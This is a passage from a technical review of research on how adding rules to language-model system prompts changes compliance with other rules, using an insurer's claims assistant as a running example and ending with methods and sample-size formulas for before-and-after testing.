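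Still, this doesn't isolate an effect of load, because some of the rules compete for space when an essay has to fit dozens of required words into a fixed word range. Vasileva's *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* likewise reports a limit on how many constraints models can satisfy together, and calls the change a phase transition.

Eliav also varied the layout and position of the rules. With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, lowered it by 8.7 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5. Bullet points and headings had no reliable advantage over plain text. But with 40 rules, Gemini 3.5 Flash followed 18.1 percentage points fewer of them when they were written as continuous prose instead of plain lines. Many of those replies contained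 no essay, only a fragment that looked like the model checking the rules. So if the insurer tidies its prompt's layout while adding the word limit, it won't know which change caused a new problem.

Some kinds of rule fail more easily than others when a model is given more to do. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, gave three models a writing task with one formatting rule and then added a second task. When the second task was a maths problem, compliance with a rule to end on an exact phrase fell by 50 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 17 for each of the other two models. Compliance with bans on certain words held up. Each type of rule was tested on only six prompts, so the exact figures are unreliable. But the pattern makes sense, since a model can easily miss an instruction that applies only at the very end. In the insurer's prompt, the same problem might affect the offer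 of a human adviser if that offer normally comes last.

### Tension between rules

IBM researchers tried to find out how much of the decline comes from rules that are hard to follow together. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* introduces their benchmark, ScaledIF, which has 538 questions with ten instructions each, plus versions with eight, six, four and two instructions. They chose the instructions to avoid outright contradictions. Even so, Llama 3.3 70B, the best of five models, followed 88% of the instructions when given two and 66% when given ten.

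To measure the tension in a list, they run their test for pairs on every two instructions in it, several times each, and count the replies that break at least one. The conflict score adds up the failure rates, counting each pair twice, and divides by the number of instructions. For a list of *k* instructions whose pairs fail at an average rate *q*, this works out as:

conflict score = (*k* − 1) × *q*

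The average score rose from 0.24 with two instructions to 2.03 with ten because longer lists contain more pairs of instructions. Dividing by *k* − 1 gives 0.24 and 0.23, so the typical pair was no harder to follow in a long list. The researchers, however, take the rise as a sign that longer lists contain more inherent conflict.

Lists with higher scores did have lower compliance. The correlation was −0.79 with two instructions and weakened to −0.37 with ten. Squaring these figures shows that the score accounts for about 62% of the variation between lists with two instructions and 14% with ten. The first result is less impressive than it seems because the two-instruction score comes from giving the model the same question and the same pair that the benchmark uses, so the correlation mostly shows that the model fails on the same cases twice. With ten instructions, most of the variation must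 come from something else. The researchers suggest conflicts among three or more instructions and a remaining effect of load.

The conflict score also lacks a baseline for each instruction on its own. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) reports such baselines. When given each rule alone, GPT-4o followed a rule about the number of sentences 73% of the time and a rule to include a title 100% of the time. If it were given both rules and they didn't affect each other, about 27% of replies would still break one of them, and the conflict score would count all of those failures as tension.

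The insurer could fix this by testing each rule alone first. Suppose that, with only one rule in place, the assistant explains insurance terms properly in 96% of replies and stays under 80 words in 95%. If the two rules don't interfere, it should obey both in about 91% of replies (0.96 × 0.95). If it obeys both in only 70%, the 21-point gap suggests that they do interfere. The team would have to test the new rule with each of the 40 old ones, as well as each of the 41 alone. At 25 replies per test, that comes to about 2,000 replies, which is manageable but enough to reveal only large effects. Many rules apply only in certain situations, so each test of a pair also needs customer messages to which both rules apply.

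The IBM researchers suggest comparing a prompt's conflict score before and after adding a rule. Comparing the average failure rate per pair would be better, because the score goes up with every added rule, even one that causes no more conflict than the others.

### Rules that succeed or fail together

Another approach is to leave all the rules in place and see which ones the model tends to break in the same replies. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) had seven models write marketing emails, product reviews, help-page entries and internal memos. Each of the 4,000 prompts contained between 1 and 20 constraints from a pool of 21. Programs checked the simpler constraints and GPT-4o mini judged the rest. For each pair of constraints, the researchers then calculated the correlation between compliance with one and compliance with the other, on a scale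 from −1 to 1.

The most consistent trade-off was between meeting a readability target and using required keywords, which had a correlation of about −0.3 in five of the seven models. A similar trade-off could affect the insurer, whose tone rule calls for plain English while its legal department may insist on exact terms. Reporting a product's features correctly and giving evidence for claims were positively correlated, also in five models.

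Other pairs of constraints were positively correlated in one model and negatively correlated in another. The correlation between requiring a special marker at the start of the text and requiring the whole reply in JSON, a structured data format, was −0.53 in Qwen3 8B and +0.63 in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Keeping a given tone was positively correlated with having a clear purpose in Mixtral 8x7B (+0.53), but the correlation was weakly negative in Gemini 2.5 Flash (−0.21). So the insurer can't assume that a result for a pair of rules in one model holds for another.

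Some of these correlations are also based on very few failures. According to the same paper, Qwen3 8B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet included the starting marker every time. On a pass-or-fail measure, a rule that a model never breaks can't be correlated with anything, so those two correlations must come from some other scoring. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, avoiding contradictions and using positive language had a correlation of 0.92, but the model followed each rule at least 99.9% of the time. A couple of garbled replies that failed every rule could produce that correlation.

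Even a solid correlation wouldn't prove that one rule interferes with another. Suppose the insurer's assistant tends to break both the word limit and the plain-English rule when a claim is complicated. The two failures would be correlated, but removing either rule might not improve compliance with the other. Rules can also interfere seriously without any correlation between the results. For example, adding the word limit might lower compliance with the plain-English rule from 95% to 70%, both in replies that stay under 80 words and in replies that don't.

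To detect interference, the team has to compare how often the assistant follows the old rule with and without the new one. Purpura and colleagues varied which constraints appeared in each prompt, so their data should allow that comparison, which would be more useful than the correlations to someone adding a rule.

### Brevity and accuracy

In *Phare* (2025), Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues at Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, made that kind of comparison of instructions to be brief. They asked 17 models factual questions in English, French and Spanish, some of them based on satire or false stories. Some system prompts were neutral, such as "Your task is to answer questions asked by the user". Others asked for short answers, such as "Answer the question briefly". They used several versions of each so that the result wouldn't depend on one wording.

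Models were worse at resisting misinformation with the brief prompts. The drop was statistically significant for 11 of the 17 models, and the largest was 20%. One question asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if a certain party won an election. No country had such a plan, but explaining that the story is false takes a sentence or two, which is longer than a one-word answer like "Italy". Le Jeune and colleagues think brevity leaves too little room to reject a false claim. That seems plausible, though they didn't test the explanation separately.

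This experiment is the closest of these to the insurer's case, because it changes a length instruction in a system prompt and measures something the instruction doesn't mention. A customer whose policy doesn't cover floods might write, "My policy covers floods, so when will you pay?" Under a word limit, the assistant might give the usual payment time and leave the mistake uncorrected.

The 80-word rule may have a smaller effect. Another of Giskard's examples, an instruction to answer "in a few words", is far stricter, and a correction about flood cover would easily fit within 80 words. The 20% was also the worst result, and six models showed no significant change. Three older models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) judged the answers by majority vote, so the result depends partly on how fairly they scored short answers.

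Mittal's experiments suggest that other rules about form can also lower accuracy. With a formatting rule and a reminder to follow it, the three models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell by 6 to 10 percentage points. On single school maths problems, o4-mini's score fell from 93.3% to 85.9%. Scores on simple factual questions hardly changed.

Mittal also reports a much larger drop for o4-mini in maths, from 93% to 27%, but the figures aren't comparable because the first is for one problem without a formatting rule and the second is for three problems in a row with such a rule. Some of the MMLU loss may also come from the scoring. If the scoring program couldn't find a phrase like "The answer is (B)", it took the first capital letter from A to D in the reply as the answer. Two of the 15 types of rule required all capitals or all lower case, which could easily lead the program to the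 wrong letter.

### Applying the results to a real prompt

Nearly all the models in these experiments have been superseded. Giskard tested models from May 2025 or earlier, and Qi, Purpura, Mittal and the IBM researchers used models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o4-mini and Llama 3.3. Eliav tested the most recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but Anthropic and Google had released successors to both by October 2026. Arize claims that newer models handle long lists of keywords much better. If so, the sizes of the other effects may have changed a lot too.

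The rule counts aren't directly comparable either. In Eliav's test, every reply had to satisfy all 40 rules. Most of the insurer's 40 rules apply only in certain situations, such as when the assistant declines a claim or a customer is distressed. If ten of them apply to a typical reply, the ten-rule results are a closer match than the 40-rule ones. The other 30 still take up space in the prompt, and these experiments don't show how much harm inactive rules do.

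None of the benchmarks measures the effect of going from 40 rules to 41. Claude Sonnet 5 lost about 51 percentage points between 20 and 40 rules, or roughly 2.6 per rule. That is an average over many different rules, and a particular rule could have no effect or lower the score by far more. The tasks also lack most of what makes the claims assistant complicated, including long conversations, access to claim records and decisions about when to involve a person.

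The direction of the main effects is more reliable. Different groups testing different models found that compliance falls as rules are added, and requests for brevity made most of the models Giskard tested worse at rejecting false claims. These results make it plausible that the 80-word rule could make the assistant drop an exception or skip a check, even though no two rules contradict each other. They are less useful for predicting which of the 40 rules the assistant will follow less often, because the pairwise correlations change from model to model.

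For the insurer, the experiments are most useful for choosing what to test first. High priorities include messages in which customers state something false about their policy, questions whose answer depends on an exception, and replies that must end with a particular offer or notice. In each case, the tester should check whether the answer is correct and whether the reply is under 80 words.

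## Experiments on deployed prompts

A few researchers have experimented on prompts that people use, instead of on benchmark tasks. Their main method is ablation, which means removing part of a prompt to see what changes. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the rest of the system and the test procedure should stay the same. The difference between the results with and without the part then estimates what it contributed. Researchers can also edit a part or add one.

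### A chef entry in a job-search agent

Lin and Liu tested for side effects in career-ops, an open-source agent that helps people decide which jobs to apply for. Career-ops builds its prompt from separate text files, or modules. One of its tasks is to score, from 1 to 5, how well the user's CV matches a job description. Lin and Liu edited other parts of the prompt and checked whether this score changed.

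Their measure is the mean paired shift:

shift = average over all jobs of (score with the edited prompt − score with the original prompt)

If three jobs score 2.0, 3.0 and 4.0 with the original prompt and 2.2, 3.0 and 4.4 with the edited one, the differences are 0.2, 0 and 0.4, so the shift is +0.2. Comparing each job with itself matters because a good match and a poor one can be three points apart, which would hide a small change. Lin and Liu then bootstrapped a 95% interval for the shift by resampling the jobs at random 10,000 times. They count a shift as leakage between modules if the interval excludes zero and the edit wasn't meant to affect the score.

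The experiment compared the original prompt with three edited versions. The first edit added 200 lines of instructions for judging recipes. The second added a "Professional Chef" entry to the table that career-ops uses to recognise types of job, along with a note on evaluating culinary work. The third changed heading levels, emoji and section order but kept the meaning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 12 job descriptions three times with each of the four prompts, for a total of 144 trials.

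| Version of the prompt | Mean score | Shift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.72 | | |
| Recipe module added (volume) | 2.69 | −0.03 | −0.19 to +0.11 |
| Chef entry added (content) | 2.89 | +0.17 | +0.03 to +0.31 |
| Headings and order changed (format) | 2.64 | −0.08 | −0.25 to +0.08 |

With the chef entry, scores rose for eight of the 12 jobs, although none of the jobs was related to cooking. No recommendation changed under any version.

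The interval makes the evidence for the rise look stronger than it is, because bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow with only 12 cases. Lin and Liu also report an effect size of 0.63, which appears to be the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. If so, an ordinary paired t-test gives a t of about 2.18 (0.63 × √12), just short of the 2.20 needed for significance at the 5% level. Lin and Liu mention a second test, corrected for multiple comparisons, but don't report its result.

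It's also doubtful that the chef entry was unrelated to the score. Lin and Liu chose the CV match because it was the score "most directly downstream" of the table they edited, and the agent's documentation supports this. According to Fernández de Valderrama, in *How career-ops scores job listings*, the step that compares the CV with the job adapts its focus to the type of job the agent has detected. A diagram in the Career-Ops project description also shows detection leading straight into the evaluation. So the edit changed a table that the scoring step relies on. Similarly, if adding "pet injury" to the insurer's list of claim types changed replies about water damage, the effect would be indirect, but a careful reader could have traced the connection beforehand. A change in the pay score would have been better evidence of leakage between unconnected parts, because career-ops bases that score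 on a web search for salaries.

Lin and Liu say the results for the other two edits rule out a general effect of added text and an effect of format, but intervals that include zero can't rule out an effect. The recipe module could have lowered scores by as much as 0.19, which is more than the chef entry raised them, and the format changes could have lowered them by as much as 0.25. The recipe result does make it unlikely that extra text alone would raise scores by 0.17, since the upper end of its interval is +0.11. It is still unclear whether 200 more lines lower scores slightly.

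The unchanged recommendations are weak evidence that the advice is unaffected. Career-ops recommends applying when the overall score reaches 4.0, and the CV match is only one part of that score. A shift of 0.17 in one part would change the advice only for jobs very near the threshold, and the 12 jobs may not have included any. Even if an edit changed the advice for one job in five, a sample of 12 could show no changes. Lin and Liu warn that small shifts compound over thousands of decisions. A steady shift would not grow with each decision, but it would change the advice for more borderline jobs as a user evaluated more jobs.

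They present the study as a proof of concept on one model and one agent, and they expect the size of such effects to vary a lot between models. They also predict that an edit will affect closely related scores more than distant ones. Someone could test this prediction with little effort by rerunning the chef edit and comparing all the scores.

### Removing blocks from Claude Code

In *Imperative Interference*, Mason (2026) reused the Claude Code prompt that he had split into 56 blocks for *Arbiter*. He judged that he could remove 22 blocks without breaking the agent's tools or security policy, and he kept the other 34 in place throughout.

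For each removable block, he wrote a probe, a user message meant to bring out the behaviour the block governs. Depending on the probe, he scored the reply by checking for banned text such as emoji, measuring its length, or having a language model judge it. He ran every probe three times on four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini Flash 2.0, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Medium 3.1), with the prompt in English, Mandarin, French and Spanish.

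By reading the prompt, he had found a contradiction between general passages that require the task list and commit instructions that forbid it. On the probe for the commit rule, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored a perfect 1.00 with the full English prompt, while Gemini Flash 2.0 scored 0.00. With the Mandarin prompt, the scores were reversed. So the same contradiction may be harmless in one model and cause constant failures in another, which no one could have predicted from the text alone.

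Mason then removed the blocks one at a time and measured the change in overall compliance. The table shows the results for five of the blocks on Claude Haiku 4.5. A negative number means compliance fell when he removed the block.

| Block removed | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| No time estimates | −0.140 | +0.078 |
| No new files | −0.099 | +0.066 |
| No overengineering | −0.098 | +0.033 |
| Repeated task-list rule | −0.090 | +0.057 |
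| Objectivity | −0.054 | +0.102 |

These seem to be averages over all 22 probes. If so, a removed block's own probe can account for a loss of at most 1/22, or 0.045. Removing the ban on time estimates lowered the average by 0.140, so at least two thirds of that loss must have come from probes for other rules. Taken at face value, this is strong evidence of indirect effects, since a ban on time estimates has no obvious connection with most of the other rules.

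Chance differences in the baselines could also explain these results. In English, all 22 removals lowered compliance. If Mason compared them all with the same baseline, and the original wording happened to do unusually well on these probes, almost any edit would have looked harmful. Similarly, an unusually poor Spanish baseline would have made most removals look helpful. Running each probe three times does little to settle this, because Mason set the temperature to zero, which makes a model give nearly the same reply each time.

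Removing a block also makes the prompt shorter, so a change in behaviour could come from the missing content or from the length. *HarnessMinusMinus* (2026), a report on the software that runs AI agents, shows how to separate the two. It tests a prompt with two paragraphs of instructions, with each paragraph alone, and with neither. Another version replaces instructions with meaningless symbols, keeping the token count the same. If the symbols work as well as the instructions, the content had little effect.

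Mason ran a related check on length. His Mandarin prompt had 57% fewer characters than the English one, so he padded it with neutral text to match. The average disagreement between models fell slightly, from 0.119 to 0.104, but some individual scores changed a lot. Gemini Flash 2.0's score rose from 0 to 1 on a rule about communicating in plain text, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 1.0 to 0.28 on a rule about when to delegate a search. These scores aren't very reliable, since each is based on three runs, but they are still a good reason not to treat Lin and Liu's result for the recipe module as proof that volume has no effect.

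### Testing pairs with a covering array

Removing one rule at a time can't show whether two rules depend on each other. Testing every pair separately takes many runs, so Mason used a covering array of strength two, a small set of tests in which every combination of settings for any two rules occurs at least once.

Here is an array of strength two for three of the insurer's rules:

| Test | 80-word limit | Explain insurance terms | Offer a human adviser |
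|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On | On | On |
| 2 | On | Off | Off |
| 3 | Off | On | Off |
| 4 | Off | Off | On |

For any two columns, the four tests include both rules on, both off, and each one on without the other. Testing every combination of all three rules would take eight tests. The difference grows quickly with the number of rules. Eight tests cover all pairs among 22 blocks, which have millions of possible combinations, and nine cover all pairs among 41 rules, which have trillions.

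Each combination occurs in the array, but the tester may not be able to tell which one caused a problem. Suppose the assistant leaves out policy exceptions only in test 1. The word limit may clash with the rule on explaining terms or with the offer of an adviser, those two may clash with each other, or the problem may occur only when all three are on. No other test has two of these rules on together, so the results fit all four explanations. The team would have to run three more tests, each with a different rule off, to narrow it down.

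A larger array has another drawback. With 41 rules and nine tests, a typical test would switch off about half of the rules. The assistant might behave quite differently with 20 rules than with 41, so a clash that appears in the shortened prompt may not occur in the full one.

On Claude Haiku 4.5, removing blocks in pairs changed compliance by an average of −0.116 in English and +0.010 in Spanish. Mason concludes that the rules form a cooperative network in English and a competitive one in Spanish, where they interfere with each other. The Spanish claim is hard to accept, since +0.010 is very close to zero and he didn't test whether the two languages differ by more than chance. He also reports a correlation of −0.274 between the effects of removing single blocks in the two languages, but with only 22 blocks, a correlation that size could easily arise by chance.

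The translation may explain part of the difference too. Gemini Flash 2.0 translated the prompt, and no native speaker checked it. Claude Code has a helper agent called Explore, and the Spanish prompt turned its name into the ordinary verb "explorar". Claude Haiku 4.5's score for using that agent fell from 1.00 to 0.22. The user's messages also stayed in English, while most customers of a Spanish assistant would write in Spanish. Whatever the cause, an insurer that runs its assistant in Spanish should test the Spanish prompt separately.

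### Effects on rules that nobody rewrote

Mason attributes the reversal to commands carrying different force in different languages. To test this, he rewrote three of the Spanish blocks as statements, changing "use these tools VERY frequently", for example, to "frequency of use: very high". He then repeated the removals in pairs, and the average effect went from +0.010 to −0.055, so removing blocks now lowered compliance.

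Three blocks that he had not rewritten also moved from positive to negative. He takes this as his strongest evidence that commands put a load on the whole prompt, so having fewer helps the model follow the rest. But two of the three had started at +0.012 and +0.011, so even a small drop would have made them negative. One fell only to about −0.06 and the other to −0.174. The third moved furthest, from +0.123 to about −0.27. With so few runs per probe, two large movements among the 19 removable blocks he left unchanged would not be surprising.

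One of the rewrites also changed an instruction's meaning. The original required the agent to use a tool proactively, but the new version only noted that the tool's status was "available". That could have affected other rules about tools whether or not the grammar mattered. The result also doesn't show that the rewritten prompt worked better, because a negative number only means that removing blocks did more harm than before.

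In a separate experiment, Mason rewrote only the commit rule, and the variance in its scores between languages fell from 0.157 to 0.029. The average change across the other 21 probes was 0.001. This suggests that rewording one rule often has little effect on the others, although larger changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out in the average.

The scoring adds some doubt to all of these results because, for some probes, the model under test also judged its own replies. The paper gives the number of these probes as seven of the 22 in its description of the method, but as 18 in a note on costs. A judge that is always too generous would have little effect on a comparison of two prompts, but one that favours a certain style of reply could make a change in style look like a change in compliance.

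The 34 blocks that stayed in place include the security policy and the tool definitions. The insurer's closest equivalents are the identity check and the claim lookup, where a failure could do more harm than a failure in tone. Mason had good reason not to remove those blocks, but he could have written probes for them. A tester can leave the identity check in the prompt and measure whether the assistant follows it less often when another rule changes.

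### One rule in a changing instruction file

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) kept one rule fixed and changed the text around it. Programmers often store standing instructions for a coding agent in a file that the agent reads at the start of each session. This file has much the same purpose as a system prompt but is separate from it. The rule told Claude Code to begin every new or modified function (a self-contained piece of a program) with the comment "// @tracked". Without the rule, the agent wrote this comment in none of 1,669 functions.

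He ran a factorial study, which tests planned combinations of several factors. He varied the length of the file, the position of the rule, the number of instruction files and whether another file contradicted the rule. The study covered 1,650 sessions and 16,050 functions. The main results below are for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| What changed | Versions compared | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
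| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule | Five places, top to bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | One, two and four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradicting rule | Absent and present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. For length and contradiction, McMillan also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. They favoured no effect over an effect by about 10 to 1 for length and 19 to 1 for contradiction. This is evidence that any effect is small, whereas a non-significant result alone may only mean the study was too small. The analysis of length tested for a steady trend, so it could have missed a rise followed by a fall.

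Eliav found that compliance falls as rules accumulate, but most of the added text in McMillan's experiment was background for a coding project, and McMillan measured compliance with only one very simple rule. McMillan's result is somewhat reassuring for the insurer if its extra rules rarely apply, but the experiment included no rule as demanding as explaining an insurance policy in plain English.

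McMillan's figures don't support his claim that the study rules out effects above about six percentage points for position and number of files. Compliance was 5.9 points lower with the rule at the bottom than at the top, with a margin of error of about 5.9 points either way, so the true loss could be anything from zero to nearly 12 points. The same goes for the six-point drop with four files.

In the contradiction test, the second file told the agent not to put comments like this inside functions. The agent still wrote the required comment just as often as before, breaking the second file's rule each time. McMillan measured compliance with the original rule alone, so his null result means only that the contradiction did not reduce compliance with that rule.

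Compliance varied much more with the task and the length of the session. The agent wrote the comment in 71.3% of functions when building a new analytics page, but in only 45.1% when reworking an existing sidebar. On average, the odds of compliance fell by 5.6% with each additional function in a session. At that rate, compliance that started at 70% would be about 57% ten functions later. The decline was uneven, and one of the three longer tasks showed no steady decline. McMillan noticed the pattern after collecting the data and says that others need to replicate it. Even before then, the pattern is a reason for the insurer to include long conversations in its tests, since a rule that works in the first reply could fail in the eighth.

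The study also contains a possible indirect effect that the paper discusses only briefly. The newer Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes replied with a question instead of writing code. It produced code in 82 of 100 trials with an instruction file and in 30 of 50 without one. McMillan avoids comparing Opus 4.7 with the other models because it ran on a different version of Claude Code, but that doesn't affect a comparison between Opus 4.7's own trials. The comment rule probably wasn't responsible for the difference, because the files also contained other project information that may have answered the agent's questions.

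### Whether the work still gets done

Other experiments on instruction files have looked at whether the agent's code works. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol a written rule to use one data format when all the existing code used another. The agents used the required format in 59 of 60 trials with the rule and in none of 60 without any guidance. Of the experiment's 240 runs, 238 passed hidden tests of whether the code worked. So a rule can change its target behaviour almost completely and leave another important result intact. But the tasks were easy enough that nearly every run passed, so a modest side effect might not have appeared.

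In *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), instruction files also made no significant difference to how many tasks four coding agents completed. The files increased the cost and the number of steps, and the agents tested more and searched more widely. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) detected no gain in correctness either, but one way of supplying the files reduced unnecessary test runs. That study could rule out only benefits larger than about 10 to 15 percentage points.

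If the insurer measured only whether customers got a correct answer, it might also miss a change in how the assistant reached that answer. For example, the assistant could start looking up the same claim three times, which would make it slower and more expensive.

### Removing an old rule and adding a new one

Testing a rule by adding it or by removing it compares the same two prompts. Taking the word limit out of the 41-rule prompt gives back the 40-rule prompt, so only the sign of the difference changes. But an organisation considering a new rule can't learn its effects by removing old ones, because each removal measures what an old rule contributes alongside the other old rules, without the new one.

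Removing rules one at a time is especially misleading when the rules overlap. *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents* (2026) tested a file of coding rules on GPT-4.1 mini. Programs averaged 1,041 characters without the file and 454 with it, a saving of about 587. The paper then tested removing each of six categories of rules in turn. Removing the rules on output format lengthened the programs by 153 characters, and removing the rule on brevity lengthened them by 62. The six effects add up to only 325 characters, which leaves 45% of the saving unaccounted for, probably because the remaining rules still keep the code short when one category is missing.

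The order of additions matters for a similar reason. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026), a paper on a robot system, adds components one at a time and notes that each gain can depend on what is already there. It therefore also removes each component from the finished system.

In the insurer's prompt, the old rule "Keep answers brief" could have this kind of relationship with the new word limit. Suppose the team counts how many replies mention a policy exception that affects the customer:

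| | Without "Keep answers brief" | With "Keep answers brief" |
|---|---|---|
| Without the 80-word limit | 96% | 94% |
| With the 80-word limit | 90% | 70% |

Removing the old rule, "Keep answers brief", from today's prompt would raise the figure from 94% to 96%, and the team would reasonably conclude that asking for brevity does little harm. Adding the word limit to the same prompt would lower it from 94% to 70%. The team could not predict this drop from the first experiment, because most of the damage occurs when both rules are present. After seeing the drop, the team could use removal to find the cause. Taking out "Keep answers brief" while keeping the word limit would bring the figure back up to 90%.

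## Before-and-after tests of a new rule

The insurer can find a drop like that before any customer does by running the old and new prompts on the same messages and comparing the replies. It is testing the reworded rule, "Keep chat messages to customers under 80 words, not counting legal notices."

### Listing what could change

The team starts with a list of behaviours that a reply can pass or fail, arranged by domain. It also notes when each behaviour applies. Six entries might look like this:

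| Domain | Behaviour | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Confirms the customer's identity | Before discussing a claim |
| Tone and length | Explains insurance terms in plain words | The reply uses such a term |
| Legal disclosures | Includes the full appeals notice | The assistant declines a claim |
| Escalation | Offers a human adviser | The customer is distressed |
| Use of tools | Looks up the claim record | Before stating a claim's status |
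| None | Mentions an exception that affects the customer | The answer depends on an exception |

The last behaviour has no domain because no rule asks for it. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied unstated requirements of this kind. They collected 60 plausible requirements, 20 each for giving travel advice, describing products and explaining code. Each prompt stated only ten of its task's requirements. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. For requirements that apply only in certain situations, as policy exceptions do, the figure was 22.9%.

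An assistant may have good habits that its prompt doesn't ask for, and these seem to be less stable than the ones it does ask for. When a newer version of a model replaced an older one, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. Yang and colleagues say unstated requirements are also less stable when the prompt changes, but for this they measured how much compliance varied between prompts that stated different requirements. The standard deviation was 8.9% for unstated requirements, more than double that for stated ones. A new rule could therefore plausibly disturb an unwritten habit, but the insurer can't tell from these results how often a habit gets worse.

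They also compared how well models followed each requirement with and without each of the others. In about 11.4% of pairs, stating one requirement lowered compliance with another by more than 5%. For example, asking for explanations that a beginner could follow made models less likely to describe error handling or the libraries a program needs. The largest drop from that request was 41.1%. However, each prompt contained ten neighbouring requirements from a circular list, so close neighbours nearly always appeared together, and some drops may have been attributed to the wrong requirement. The main models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, are also old now.

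The insurer could find its own unwritten requirements by asking claims staff what they would never leave out of a reply and by reading past complaints. It could also compare its list with the six categories of risk that *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) proposes for fields such as healthcare: factual errors and omissions, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security, bias, instability after changes, and deliberate misuse. None of the insurer's five domains covers bias, so the team might add a check on whether customers who write in poor English hear about the same exceptions as everyone else.

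Suppose the finished list has 40 checks, 32 based on written rules (a few rules share a check) and eight on unwritten ones.

### Choosing the cases

Some test cases should come from situations where the pattern screen predicted trouble, such as declined claims and questions that depend on an exception.

*PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) automates the writing of difficult test cases. It uses a language model to extract a prompt's output rules and a description of valid inputs. It then reverses each rule and writes test inputs for both versions. The reverse of the insurer's rule on appeals would be to decline a claim without the notice. A test written from it might be a customer who says, "Just tell me yes or no, are you paying? I don't want the small print."

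They tried the tool on 22 prompts and four models, three of them small. Tests written from the opposites of the rules produced more rule-breaking in all four models than tests written from the rules themselves. But a language model judged the replies, and any reply it wrongly flagged as breaking a rule counted as a success for the test.

The insurer would have to borrow the idea rather than the tool, because the tool doesn't support conversations of several turns. The tool also derives its tests from the written rules, so someone would have to add the unwritten requirements by hand. Its judge checks only whether a reply complies with the prompt and isn't given the customer's message, so it could detect a missing greeting, but not a failure to mention the 30-day exception to a customer who has been abroad for six weeks and needs to know about it.

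Other cases should be a random sample of ordinary chats, including ones that look irrelevant to the new rule. For these, someone should read the old and new replies side by side, without knowing which is which, and note any difference that might matter. This is the team's best chance of noticing a change that none of the 40 checks covers.

Yang and colleagues give a formula for how many examples a person must read to have a 95% chance of noticing a problem:

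number of examples = log(0.05) / log(1 − relevant × violated × noticed)

The three terms are the share of examples in which the requirement applies, the share of those in which the model breaks it, and the chance that the reader notices. If exceptions matter in 5% of chats, the assistant omits them in 30% of those, and the reader notices half of the omissions, the team needs to read about 400 chats. Reading only 20 would very likely miss the problem.

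The team should report the two sets of cases separately. A fall from 94% to 70% on questions that depend on an exception is a loss of 24 percentage points, but if only 5% of chats raise such questions, about 1.2% of all chats get worse. The 24-point figure is better for detecting the problem, and the 1.2% figure is better for judging how many customers it would affect.

### Running the two prompts

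As in an ablation, everything except the prompt should stay the same, including the claim records that the assistant looks up. The team should also alternate between the prompts instead of running one this week and the other next week, in case the provider changes the model in between. Yang and colleagues found that replacing the May 2024 version of GPT-4o with the August version made it 48% less likely, on average, to produce text that readers could skim, a change that a team might have blamed on its prompt if it had changed the prompt at the same time.

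Conversations are harder to replay than single questions because once the assistant replies differently under the new prompt, the customer's next recorded message may no longer make sense. Testers usually avoid this by giving both prompts the same conversation up to a certain point and comparing only the next reply. But if all the earlier replies came from the old prompt, the assistant sees several long messages of its own and may copy their length. So the team also needs some conversations run from the start under each prompt, with a person or another model playing the customer. These should last eight or ten turns, because McMillan saw compliance decline over long coding sessions.

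A model can give different replies to the same message, so the team runs every case several times under each prompt. Comparing two runs of the old prompt shows how much changes by chance. If 18 of 600 cases switch between passing and failing the identity check across those two runs, then 24 switches between the old and new prompts would not be very surprising.

Repeated runs don't replace new cases, however. Running 100 cases ten times each produces 1,000 replies but still covers only 100 situations. The simplest approach is to average each case's runs under each prompt, subtract one average from the other, and analyse the differences case by case.

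### How many cases are enough

Suppose a behaviour occurs in 80% of replies and the team wants to be able to detect a fall to 77%. It uses a 5% significance level, which means that a harmless rule would trigger the alarm 5% of the time. It also wants 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The standard formula for two separate sets of cases multiplies a constant by the variation in the results and divides by the square of the difference:

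cases per prompt = 7.84 × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.03² ≈ 2,900

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a fall of 1.5 points would take about four times as many cases.

A paired comparison, like Lin and Liu's, gives both prompts the same cases. Only cases whose result changes provide evidence about the difference. The approximate formula becomes:

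cases = 7.84 × (share worse + share better) / (share worse − share better)²

If 6% of cases change from pass to fail and 3% change from fail to pass, the pass rate still falls by three points, but the team needs only 7.84 × 0.09 / 0.03², or 784 cases. The team needs fewer cases because most results stay the same. If the two prompts' results on a case were unrelated, about 34% of cases would change, and the team would again need about 2,900.

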